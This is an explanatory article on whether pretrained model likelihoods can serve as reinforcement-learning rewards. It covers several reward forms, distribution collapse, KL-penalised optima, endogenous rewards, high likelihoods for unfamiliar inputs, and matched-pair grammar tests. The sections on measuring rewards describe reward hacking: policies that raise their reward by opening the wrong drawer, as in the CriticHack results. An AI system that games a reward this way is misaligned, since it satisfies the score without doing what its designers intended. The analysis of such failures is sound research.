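# Whether pretrained model likelihoods can serve as reward signals for specified behaviour

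## What a likelihood reward is and the forms it takes

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the policy, by trial and error. The policy observes its surroundings and picks an action, such as a small arm movement for a robot or the next word for a language model. A reward function scores what happened with a number, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase its total reward over time. The reward is the only guide to which behaviour to reinforce, so if a robot arm scores higher for knocking a cup over than for picking it up, the policy will learn to knock cups over.

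A likelihood reward is a probability (for images and video, often a probability density) assigned by a generative model, which has learned to produce text, images or video from many examples. The model receives what the policy did and a sentence describing what it should have done, and the resulting probability is used as the reward. The model is not first trained on success labels or human preferences.

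Likelihood rewards are attractive because they would save work. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) describes writing reward functions by hand as laborious and prone to bad outcomes. An engineer can reward a simulated humanoid for standing up by measuring the height of its centre of mass, but a formula for kneeling, or for standing with hands on hips, is much harder to write. The usual alternative is to collect human judgements of many attempts, which *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) calls very expensive. A model trained on captioned pictures from the internet has already been trained on many images of people kneeling, and it takes a sentence as input. If its probabilities were reliable, anyone who could describe a behaviour could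 train a policy to perform it.

### How a model yields a likelihood

An autoregressive model, the kind behind most chatbots, produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it outputs a probability for every possible next token, given all that came before. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps:

p(sentence | context) = p(token 1 | context) × p(token 2 | token 1, context) × … × p(last token | all earlier tokens, context)

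The context can be a prompt, an image or a video. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that scoring an existing sentence takes less time than writing a new one, because all the tokens are already there and the model can evaluate their probabilities in parallel. The product of several hundred such probabilities is tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A gap of 1 between two log-likelihoods means one item is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

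The same procedure works for video after compression. Escontrela and colleagues trained an encoder that turns each 64-by-64-pixel frame into a small grid of discrete codes, then trained a second network to predict the codes one at a time, frame by frame. The log-likelihood of a clip is the sum of the log-probabilities of its codes. This is an approximation, since computing the exact probability of a frame would require adding up the probabilities for every combination of codes that could have produced it.

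Diffusion models, which power many image generators, need a detour. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture and the network learns to predict the noise from the spoiled picture and its caption. To generate, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. No step outputs a probability, but the prediction error can stand in for one: the smaller the error on a given picture, the more probable that picture is under the model. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, use

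log p(image | text) ≈ constant − average of (true noise − predicted noise)²

where the average runs over many random draws of noise at many strengths. The right-hand side comes from a lower bound on the log-likelihood, the one that diffusion models train on. Li and colleagues dropped a small term and the weights that the bound places on different noise strengths, so what remains is a convenient relative of the bound.

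The error also depends heavily on the noise drawn. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog, the error varied widely from one noise sample to another, but the difference in error between the prompts "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" varied much less. Li and colleagues therefore reuse the same noise for every prompt and compare only differences. *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the theory for such differences. For an ideal noise predictor, half the gap between the error without the text and the error with it, integrated over all noise levels, equals log p(image | text) − log p(image) exactly, because the constant cancels. Real networks are not ideal, and because the two errors enter with opposite signs, the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference.

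### Four forms

Researchers have read at least four different probabilities off pretrained models and used them as scores or rewards.

The *behaviour likelihood* is the probability of the behaviour given the instruction. It rewards a policy for producing what the generative model would be likely to produce. Escontrela and colleagues reward their policy at every step with the log-probability of the next video frame given the preceding ones, plus a bonus for exploring. Their version is narrower than the general idea because it uses a task label instead of a sentence as the instruction, and it requires demonstrations because the video model learned from expert recordings of the tasks.

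The *instruction likelihood* is instead the probability of the instruction's words given the behaviour. To compute it, one gives the recording to any model that writes text about pictures or video and adds up the log-probabilities of the words in the instruction. Lin and colleagues score captions against images this way. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) tried it on robot videos in *TOPReward* and found it less effective than the answer-token reward they adopted instead. They suspect that words for visible objects become probable whether or not anything happens to the objects. If the instruction is to peel the apple, an apple in view already raises the probability of "apple".

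The *answer-token reward* is computed from the probability of a model's answer to a question about success. Chen and colleagues give a vision-language model the robot video and a statement that it shows the robot completing the instruction, then ask whether the statement is true. The reward is the log-probability of the single token "True". *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) uses a similar method for still images, taking the probability of "Yes" when the model is asked whether a figure shows the described scene. The method involves no training, but Chen and colleagues did use labels to choose the token. They chose "True" because its average probability differed most between successful and failed recordings.

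The *reference-answer reward* belongs to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The policy receives a question, writes its reasoning, and earns the probability that the model then assigns to a known correct answer. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, write it as

reward = log p(reference answer | question, reasoning)

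This form specifies the behaviour with a correct answer, while the other forms use a description. It needs no verifier (a program that checks whether an answer is right), so it extends to long proofs and free-form replies that no program can mark. In this formula the probability comes from the policy, so the scorer changes during training, whereas a video model used as a reward typically stays frozen.

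The choice of formula affects how much a single unlikely token changes the reward. The method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses the probability of the reference answer rather than its logarithm. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that this equals the average score from sampling many answers and awarding 1 for each exact match. *RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the individual tokens instead. For a hypothetical reference answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, its logarithm about −10.5, and the average 0.9. If one token's probability drops to 0.01, perhaps because the policy's reasoning led towards a synonym, the product shrinks 90-fold and the logarithm falls to about −15, but the average falls only to 0.891. *RLPR* uses the average because it found the product too sensitive to small variations in wording.

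### The identity that links behaviour and instruction

Bayes' rule ties the behaviour likelihood to the instruction likelihood. The joint probability of a behaviour and an instruction equals p(behaviour | instruction) × p(instruction), and it also equals p(instruction | behaviour) × p(behaviour). Setting the two products equal, rearranging and taking logarithms gives

log p(behaviour | instruction) − log p(behaviour) = log p(instruction | behaviour) − log p(instruction)

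The left side is a log-likelihood ratio that measures how much more probable the behaviour becomes when the model is given the instruction. The right side measures how much more probable the instruction becomes when the model is given the behaviour. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) write out the identity for robot actions in *LangForce*, also conditioning every term on the camera image. Lin and colleagues write it for images and captions.

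When a policy trains on a single instruction, log p(instruction) is the same for every behaviour, so ranking behaviours by instruction likelihood gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio. The raw behaviour likelihood can give a different order, because log p(behaviour) varies a great deal between behaviours. When a test instead holds one recording fixed and varies the sentence, the behaviour likelihood gives the same order as the ratio, and the instruction likelihood is biased towards common sentences. In an example from Lin and colleagues, people are posing in a kitchen, but "people are cooking in a kitchen" is a slightly more probable English sentence than "people are posing in a kitchen". *MASS* (2025) traces the bias to single words. A captioning model can give a word high probability because it often follows the preceding words, whatever the picture contains. Subtracting log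 p(instruction) corrects for this, though Lin and colleagues warn that full subtraction tends to inflate the scores of rare sentences, and they sometimes subtract only a fraction.

The identity holds exactly only when all four terms come from one joint distribution. A video generator and a video captioner are separate networks with separate training data, so the two sides of the identity may not be equal.

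Giving a model an instruction also doesn't guarantee that the instruction affects its probabilities. Lian and colleagues trained a robot-control model with the instructions hidden, and it still succeeded at 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated household tasks, against 47.8% for the model with instructions, because the scene alone indicated the task. On a set of tasks where the same scene could come with several different instructions, success was 9.8% without the instruction and 97.4% with it. A generative model that had learned the same shortcut would be a poor source of reward. The log ratio of its likelihoods with and without the instruction would be near zero for every behaviour, and its raw likelihood would favour whatever people usually do in that scene.

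### An example with invented figures

Suppose the instruction is "open the middle drawer", and a video model scores each of three recordings of a robot twice, once with the instruction and once without it. The figures below are invented.

| What the robot does | Log-likelihood with the instruction | Log-likelihood without it | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | −100 | −99 | −1 |
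| Opens the upper drawer | −140 | −150 | +10 |
| Opens the middle drawer | −139 | −151 | +12 |

Raw likelihood rewards the robot most for standing still, by a wide margin, because a motionless scene is easy to predict and the instruction lowers its probability by far too little to offset that. Escontrela and colleagues had this problem with a real video model. At full frame rate, it gave high likelihoods to clips of a stationary arm and produced policies that rarely moved the arm.

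The ratio removes the head start, so the middle drawer ranks first and standing still ranks last. By Bayes' rule, the recording of the middle drawer makes the instruction about 160,000 times more probable than it was before (e to the power 12), while the recording of the upper drawer makes it about 22,000 times more probable. The wrong drawer earns 10 of the correct drawer's 12 points because both recordings show an arm opening a drawer in a cabinet. Only 2 points depend on the word "middle". An estimation error of that size would put the wrong drawer first, and such an error is easy to imagine in the noisy averages of a diffusion model.

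In practice, methods can mix raw and relative scores. Luo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, reward simulated humanoids, dogs and robot arms using a frozen text-to-image model and a one-line description. One term of their reward is the noise-prediction error without the text minus the error with it, which amounts to a sample of the log-likelihood ratio within a chosen range of noise levels. The other term is the squared distance between the two predictions. Kong and colleagues use the same distance, integrated over noise levels, as an alternative estimate of how closely the text and image are related. The two estimates agree on average for an ideal model, but a squared distance is never negative. Unlike the −1 in the table, it cannot show that the instruction made a recording less probable.

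### Similarity scores and trained reward models

Two other kinds of automatic reward resemble these closely enough to cause confusion. CLIP, an image-and-text model from 2021, converts a picture into one vector and a sentence into another, and its training pushes matching pairs together and mismatched pairs apart. Rocamonde and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as a reward. CLIP cannot generate anything, and it assigns no probability to a picture or to a sentence. Its similarity score is nevertheless a cousin of the ratio. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, set out the relation:

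p(image | text) / p(image) = exp(scale × similarity) / Z(text)

where Z is a normalising term that depends only on the text. For one fixed instruction, a perfectly trained CLIP would therefore rank images exactly as the log-likelihood ratio does. It estimates the ratio without ever estimating the likelihoods that make it up.

Trained reward models differ from likelihood rewards in where their knowledge of success comes from. To tune chatbots, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a model that gives the preferred response the higher score. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the usual method as maximum likelihood, but this refers to the likelihood of the annotators' choices. In robotics, *Large Reward Models* (2026) trains Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, on a structured dataset until it writes out usable rewards. Chen and colleagues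 read the probability of "True" from a model of the same family without such training, so models from this family can supply rewards with or without it.

Some rewards use a video generator without measuring how probable the behaviour is. *Dream2Reward* (2026) lists several, including the uncertainty of the generator's predictions and how closely generated video matches actual video.

### Measuring whether the reward is right

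Opening the upper drawer is a *near miss*, which is behaviour that resembles the instructed behaviour but violates the instruction in one respect. Near misses are the hard cases for any score that responds to the general look of a scene.

One way to test a score is with matched pairs of items that differ only in whether they meet the specification. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the item that meets the specification scores higher, and guessing gives 50%. The other common measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

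Pairwise accuracy and AUROC can disagree. In the invented example, the raw likelihood scores the success at −139 and the matched wrong-drawer attempt at −140, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. Its AUROC against both failures together is 0.5, because standing still scores higher than the success. A score can also have a high AUROC and low pairwise accuracy, which is harder to notice. AUROC over all failures is a weighted average of the AUROC against near misses and against everything else, so a test set full of robots that fumble and achieve nothing can give a high AUROC to a score that cannot tell one drawer from another. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Robometer, a trained reward model, had an AUROC of 0.850 overall and 0.539 against wrong-drawer attempts.

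Both measures use only the order of the rewards, but the size of the differences between them also affects how a policy trains. By the ratio in the table, a policy that has been standing still gains 11 points by opening the upper drawer and only 2 more by switching to the middle one. If it keeps opening the upper drawer, it has raised its reward without doing what the designers wanted, which is called *reward hacking*.

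One question about a likelihood reward is whether it ranks the specified behaviour above all the alternatives, including near misses. Researchers can test this on fixed sets of captions, images or recordings.

A reward may peak in the right place and still give an untrained policy no guidance. Rocamonde and colleagues saw this when they used CLIP as the reward on a standard task in which a car must climb a hill. The reward was highest at roughly the correct spot, but its values elsewhere were so uneven that training failed until they redrew the scene with realistic textures.

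Training a policy to optimise the score makes some behaviours far more common than they were in any test set, and a rising success rate can hide a rise in near misses. In the *CriticHack* experiments, policies trained on Robometer opened both the correct drawer and the wrong drawer more often.

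## Theory: what a policy learns by maximising a likelihood

If a policy is trained only to maximise log p(behaviour | instruction), and the training works perfectly, it will always produce the one behaviour with the highest probability under the model, because mixing in any other would lower its average reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse. It doesn't depend on poor exploration or a badly chosen reward. The paper points out that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would push a language model towards writing a single best text.

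A robot that has to open a drawer needs only one reliable way to do it, so losing variety may not matter. Collapse onto the most probable behaviour does harm when that behaviour is a poor example of what the instruction describes.

### Most probable versus typical

Escontrela and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weighted coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 tosses, the probability of getting all heads is 0.6^1,000, or about 2^-737. Any particular sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails has a probability of about 2^-971. The all-heads sequence is more than 10^70 times as probable as any one of those sequences, but it practically never occurs, because there is only one way to get all heads and about 2^966 ways to get exactly 600. The number of heads falls between 570 and 630 around 95% of the time.

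Now suppose a policy replaces the coin. It picks heads or tails 1,000 times, and the reward for each pick is its log-probability under the coin. The reward is −0.51 for heads and −0.92 for tails, so the policy learns to pick heads every time. This is the most probable sequence, but it looks very different from the coin's typical output, which has about 600 heads and 400 tails.

The same is true of images. Escontrela and colleagues note that the likeliest image under a model of handwritten digits is often a blank background, although the training set contains no blank images. Similarly, the likeliest video can be a motionless scene.

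For text, producing only the most probable output is partly defensible, since someone who wants a translation or a summary usually wants only one. Korbak and colleagues consider this defence but reply that the most probable output is often poor. Better training data doesn't remove the problem. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) analyses open-ended writing with a reward equal to each token's log-probability under a specialist model fine-tuned on high-quality text of the right kind. This reward still has what the paper calls a triviality bias. To correct it, the paper proposes comparing the specialist with a generalist model, so that a token gets less reward if it is also probable under the generalist.

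### Matching a distribution requires entropy too

Escontrela and colleagues wanted their policy to behave like the experts in the training videos, which means matching the video model's whole distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution q is from the model's distribution p:

KL(q ‖ p) = average under q of [log q(x) − log p(x)]

= (average under q of −log p(x)) − (average under q of −log q(x))

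= cross-entropy − entropy of q

The KL divergence from the policy's distribution q to the pretrained model's distribution p, written KL(q‖p), is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Minimising it is the same as maximising the average log-likelihood that p assigns to the policy's behaviour plus the entropy of q, which measures how varied that behaviour is. A likelihood reward includes only the log-likelihood term.

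In the coin example, adding the second term, entropy, reverses the ranking of two policies. A policy that always picks heads has an average log-likelihood of −511 and an entropy of 0, for a total of −511. A policy that picks heads at random 60% of the time has a lower average log-likelihood, −673, but its entropy is 673, so its total is 0, the highest possible.

Escontrela and colleagues included an exploration bonus in their reward for this reason. The entropy of a stream of video is hard to compute, so they substituted existing bonuses that reward a policy for reaching unfamiliar observations. The policy matches the model's distribution exactly only if the bonus is the true entropy with a weight of 1. With a weight of one half, the best policy would pick heads 69% of the time instead of 60%.

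### The optimum under a KL penalty

When developers train language models by reinforcement learning, they usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's distribution away from where it started. The policy then maximises

average under q of r(x) − b × KL(q ‖ p₀)

where r is the reward, p₀ is the starting distribution and b is the strength of the penalty. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms turns this into

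−b × average under q of log [ q(x) / (p₀(x) exp(r(x)/b)) ]

The expression p₀(x) exp(r(x)/b) doesn't sum to 1 over all x, so let Z be its sum and define

q\*(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z

The objective becomes b log Z − b × KL(q ‖ q\*). Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is largest when q equals q\*. The optimal policy is therefore the starting distribution multiplied by exp(reward/b) and rescaled.

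Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting distribution as the prior and the reward as evidence. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and b is 1, the optimum is the starting distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. An answer-token reward at b = 1 likewise reweights the starting behaviours by the probability of "True". The formula gives only the target, because a real network may be unable to represent the optimum, or training may fail to reach it.

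Take the raw behaviour likelihood as the reward, and let the policy start from the model without the instruction. At b = 1 the optimum is proportional to

p(x) × p(x | instruction), which is proportional to p(x)² × p(instruction | x)

The optimum squares the prior, which is how common a behaviour is in general, but not how well the behaviour fits the instruction. If the policy instead starts from the model with the instruction already in its prompt, the optimum is p(x | instruction) raised to the power 1 + 1/b. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) derives this version for a language model that trains on its own likelihoods.

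With the log-likelihood ratio as the reward and the same uninstructed start, the optimum is

p(x) × [p(x | instruction) / p(x)]^(1/b), rescaled

At b = 1, the two copies of p(x) cancel and leave p(x | instruction), the model's distribution when given the instruction, with no collapse or double counting. As b approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the behaviour with the highest ratio, which by Bayes' rule is the behaviour that makes the instruction most probable.

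The behaviour that maximises the likelihood ratio can be just as untypical as the most probable one. Suppose the instruction is "use the 60% coin", and without it the model assumes a fair coin. A sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails has a log-likelihood ratio of 20, while 1,000 heads has a ratio of 182. The all-heads sequence is therefore far stronger evidence for the weighted coin, even though that coin almost never produces it. The table gives the share of heads under the optimal policy for both rewards.

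| Penalty strength b | Raw likelihood, starting from the 60% coin | Log-likelihood ratio, starting from a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 98% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 100% |

Matching the model isn't always desirable either. In the drawer example from the previous section, the invented video model gave standing still a much higher likelihood than opening any drawer, even when given the instruction. If the three recordings are the only options, a policy trained on the ratio at b = 1 will reproduce that imbalance and stand still. Opening the middle drawer overtakes standing still only when b falls below 0.25.

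Dividing by a small b also magnifies errors. At b = 0.1, an estimation error that put the upper drawer one point ahead of the middle one would make the wrong drawer about 60,000 times as probable as the right one. The same calculation can help predict which failures training will make common.

### Reading a reward off a language model's logits

In the work discussed so far, engineers chose to use the likelihood as a reward. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Generalist Reward Models*, arguing that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function, which they call the endogenous reward, and that reinforcement learning on it provably improves the model. Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour.

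They treat writing as a series of decisions. The state s is the text so far, and the action a is the next token. Suppose an expert writer maximises total reward plus an entropy bonus (with a weight of 1, to keep the formulas short). Such an expert picks each token with probability

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / sum over all tokens a′ of exp Q(s, a′)

where Q(s, a) is the reward for choosing a now plus the most the expert can collect afterwards, with the entropy bonus included. A language model turns its raw output scores, called logits, into probabilities by the same formula. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that the parallel goes further. Ordinary next-token training optimises the same objective as an established method of inverse reinforcement learning, so the trained logits can serve as the Q-values. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a similar equivalence for supervised fine-tuning, where a model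 learns from demonstrations.

Once Q is known, the reward follows. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the sum in the formula above, which is the value of being in state s. Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, so subtracting that value recovers the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(next state)

This step is the inverse soft Bellman operator. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π gives Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s), and substituting that in gives

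r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(next state)

Over a whole response, every intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, and the total is

log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt) − V(end)

The value at the end of a response is zero because no rewards remain, and the value of the prompt is the same for every response. The endogenous reward therefore ranks responses to the same prompt by raw log-likelihood.

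The results on collapse apply fully here. If the reinforcement learning included the entropy bonus from the derivation, the optimal policy would be the model it started from, because the logits are already the correct Q-values for this reward. Training changes the model only because it omits the bonus, which makes producing the most probable response optimal. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the process can't bring further gains, because extracting a new reward from the improved policy and training again would return the same policy.

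Two error bounds give a reason to expect a gain the first time a model is trained on its endogenous reward. Let H be the length of the response and ε the largest difference between the model's and the expert's log-probabilities for any token in any context. The original model's true reward falls short of the expert's by at most an amount proportional to H²ε. For the policy trained on the endogenous reward, the bound is proportional to Hε. The original model's bound grows faster with length because an early mistake can lead the model into contexts where it makes more mistakes.

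### Is the training text an expert demonstration?

The proof assumes that the training text came from an expert who was close to maximising the true reward. Under that assumption, the expert's more probable responses are also the better ones, so it makes sense to seek the most probable response.

Applied to the coin, the same method would treat the tosses as choices and infer that the tosser values heads above tails, with 1,000 heads as the best possible result. That inference would be sound if a person were choosing the sides, but it is meaningless for a coin. Internet text falls between these two cases, because people write for many purposes and a popular misconception can appear more often than its correction.

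Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the same reward formula in *LC-ERD*, saying it measures "statistical likelihood rather than deductive soundness". Their method samples several solutions to a problem, keeps those whose results pass a check, and adds a reward for staying close to the consensus among them. They report reasoning accuracy 8.5% to 14.2% above standard endogenous rewards. The check reintroduces some of the outside information that an endogenous reward was meant to avoid. Li, Xu and colleagues themselves warn that a model could reward its own factual errors when these fit the patterns it has learned.

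The error ε could also be large, because it is a maximum over every possible context, and next-token training corrects the model only on contexts in the training data. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length, and that a policy in training visits regions further and further from the data, where a reward model must extrapolate.

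Li, Xu and colleagues tested their reward on RM-Bench, where a reward model must pick the better of two responses. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, for both the endogenous reward and an answer-token reward. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for these two and for the best of the four trained reward models they compared. The "hard" column covers pairs in which the worse response has the more elaborate style.

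| Reward | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Answer-token reward | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Best trained reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |

The average is impressive for a method with no reward training, but on maths and code, where being right matters most, the endogenous reward scores barely above the 50% expected from guessing. On the hard pairs it is no better than guessing, and the answer-token reward from the same model does better. The test is also weak evidence about raw internet text as a demonstration, because developers had already trained this chat model on chosen examples and human preferences. Its high safety score may come from that training.

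The experiments also add up the reward differently from the theory. On RM-Bench, the first token has a weight of 1 and each later token counts 7% less than the one before, down to a floor of 0.03 at around the fiftieth token. With unequal weights the V terms no longer cancel, so the score is no longer the log-likelihood plus a constant, and the benchmark figures are for a related but different reward from the one in the proof. The weighting may help by reducing a bias against long answers, since every extra token lowers a response's likelihood.

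Another test bears on whether the reward follows a written specification. Li, Xu and colleagues gave the model a prompt for one of four domains and measured how well it picked the responses suited to each. Every prompt did best on its own domain. On academic data, the academic prompt scored 76.9% and the entertainment prompt 30.4%. Some differences were much smaller. On business data, the business prompt scored 69.2% and the academic prompt 67.2%.

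In a policy-training experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned from maths problems, with rewards from a frozen copy of itself. Its average over five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1 to 22.8, and the smallest on AIME 2024, from 19.0 to 20.4. In this experiment, each token's weight was 5% lower than the previous token's, with no floor, so the first 45 tokens carried about 90% of the total weight in a solution that could run to 1,024 tokens.

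In Li, Xu and colleagues' example, the original model drifts into writing Python code and inventing the code's output, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution. Part of the gain may therefore come from staying on topic and stopping in time. They compare the trained model only with the original, so the experiment can't separate these effects from better reasoning.

### High likelihood for unfamiliar inputs

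A policy in training produces behaviour unlike anything in the model's training data, especially early on. A likelihood reward would keep the policy close to familiar behaviour if the model gave unfamiliar behaviour a low likelihood. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) found that generative models can fail badly at giving unfamiliar data a low likelihood.

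Glow, an image model that computes exact densities, was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. It then assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of pictures unlike any the model had seen. Images of a single flat colour had even higher likelihoods, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

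Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect, as did an average over five separately trained copies of Glow. The effect also appeared when a model trained on images of clothing was tested on handwritten digits, but not when a model trained on house numbers was tested on CIFAR-10.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the asymmetry with an approximation. When two sets of images have the same average pixel values, the gap in their average log-likelihood is roughly

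½ × (curvature of log p) × (variance of the new images − variance of the training images)

The curvature is negative because the log-density falls away from its peak, so images that vary less than the training images score higher. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the CIFAR-10 photographs but a smaller variance in all three colour channels. If this account is right, making an image greyer should raise its likelihood, and it did for both sets.

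Flat images are a close counterpart to the all-heads sequence. They lie near the peak of the density, whereas ordinary photographs are individually less probable but far more numerous. A robot policy rewarded for raw video likelihood has some control over what the camera records, so it could raise its reward by making the picture plainer. The networks in this study were small by current standards and took no text prompt, so the results don't establish how large the effect would be in a modern video model.

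A log-likelihood ratio should help, because plainness raises both of its terms, but how much it helps depends on the second term. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tests a ratio between a model of CIFAR-10 and a background model of altered images. With blurred images as the background, the ratio separated house numbers from photographs with an AUROC of 0.947. Brightening the house numbers by 80% lowered the AUROC to 0.312, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. With random alterations instead of blur, the AUROC was 0.050 even at normal brightness. Subtracting the same model's log-likelihood without the instruction is a different correction and may cancel more of the image's general appearance, but these results are a reason not to assume that every ratio will work.

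### What a model can gain from its own likelihoods

A model that trains on its own likelihoods receives no new information about the world, but Huang and colleagues explain how it can still improve. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is, in the worst case, NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known. Training can use computation for that search and store the result in the network. They call this sharpening because it concentrates probability on responses the model already rated highly.

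Sharpening improves performance only if high-likelihood responses are also good ones, which Huang and colleagues state as a tacit assumption. They found support for it on reasoning tasks. Across six tasks and seven models, drawing 50 responses to each question and keeping the one with the highest log-likelihood often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. On a set of maths problems, correct solutions from Phi3.5-Mini had noticeably higher likelihoods than incorrect ones. However, choosing the best of 50 is mild optimisation, because the candidates are sampled from the model and so rarely include extreme and untypical responses.

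How hard sharpening is depends on coverage, the probability the model gives its most likely response. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient as the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by that probability. They prove that any method that only draws samples from the model and evaluates their likelihoods needs, in the worst case, a number of samples that grows with this coefficient. If the most likely response has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the model needs about 1,000 samples to produce it once. For the all-heads sequence, the coefficient is 2^737, which means far too many samples to draw in practice.

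A policy rewarded for each toss would still find the all-heads sequence quickly, by learning to pick heads one toss at a time. Huang and colleagues prove a related result for language models, that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the dependence on coverage when the model class has suitable structure. Better exploration therefore makes sharpening more efficient and also lets the policy find untypical optima.

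Near ties in likelihood are a further difficulty. For one reinforcement learning method without exploration, the guarantee requires the most probable response to lead every other response by some margin. The number of samples in the bound grows with the inverse square of that margin, so cutting the margin to a tenth multiplies the bound by 100. The margin is small when, for example, a near miss is almost as likely as the correct behaviour.

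The argument about new information applies to a model that scores itself. When a separate video model scores a robot, the robot's policy can learn movements it could not produce at the start, as long as exploration eventually finds them. A KL penalty restricts this, because the closed-form optimum reweights the starting distribution, so a behaviour that starts with zero probability stays at zero under any finite reward. The policy also cannot learn which drawer to open from a scorer that gives the middle and upper drawers the same likelihood.

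## Matched-pair tests on text

A matched-pair test of a text likelihood counts how often a language model, with no training for the task, gives the better of two texts the higher probability. The two texts share a topic, a length and nearly all their words, so the effects of these on likelihood mostly cancel, and the gap in log-likelihood reflects the one difference under test. The test doesn't show how the better text would score against texts outside the pair, which matters because a policy in training can produce any text.

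### Grammatical pairs

The standard test of this kind comes from linguistics. *BLiMP* (2019) has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, and each set isolates one grammatical contrast. A program generated the sentences from templates that linguists had written, and crowd workers checked the labels. In an example from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), "Craig explored that grocery store" should be more probable than "Craig explored that grocery stores".

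Models choose correctly in about 80% of such pairs, according to Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, who also explain why the pairing matters. They suppose that a writer starts with a message and usually expresses it grammatically, but makes an error with a small probability ε. Then, approximately,

log p(grammatical sentence) = log p(message)

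log p(ungrammatical sentence) = log p(message) + log ε + constant

The two sentences in a matched pair should have the same meaning, so that the difference between their log-probabilities reflects only the error. If their meanings differ, that can affect the probabilities more than the error does. For example, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", because people seldom write about more than one moon.

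Hu and colleagues then pooled the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English datasets, without pairing them, and measured how well likelihood separated the two groups. The AUROC never exceeded 0.75, whether they used the raw log-likelihood, the average per token or any of three other corrections. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that the per-token log-likelihood from the open model Gemma-2-9B ranked 86% of pairs correctly in a set of Dutch sentences, but its AUROC over the same sentences was 0.63. A policy's attempts differ from one another in many ways, so the AUROC is the better guide to how well likelihood would work as a reward.

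Word frequency also affects sentence likelihoods much more than pairwise accuracy. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, regenerated all the BLiMP sets with words of controlled frequency, from typically about ten occurrences per million down to less than one in ten million. From the most common words to the rarest, the log-likelihood of the grammatical sentences fell by 2.58 per word on average, or about 15 points for a six-word sentence. Pairwise accuracy across seven pretrained models was between 75.7% and 78.6% with common words, and only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with the rarest. Rare words make both sentences in a pair less probable by a similar amount, so their order usually stays the same. If a reward compared a rare-word sentence with a common-word one, the drop would affect only the rare-word sentence and could change the order.

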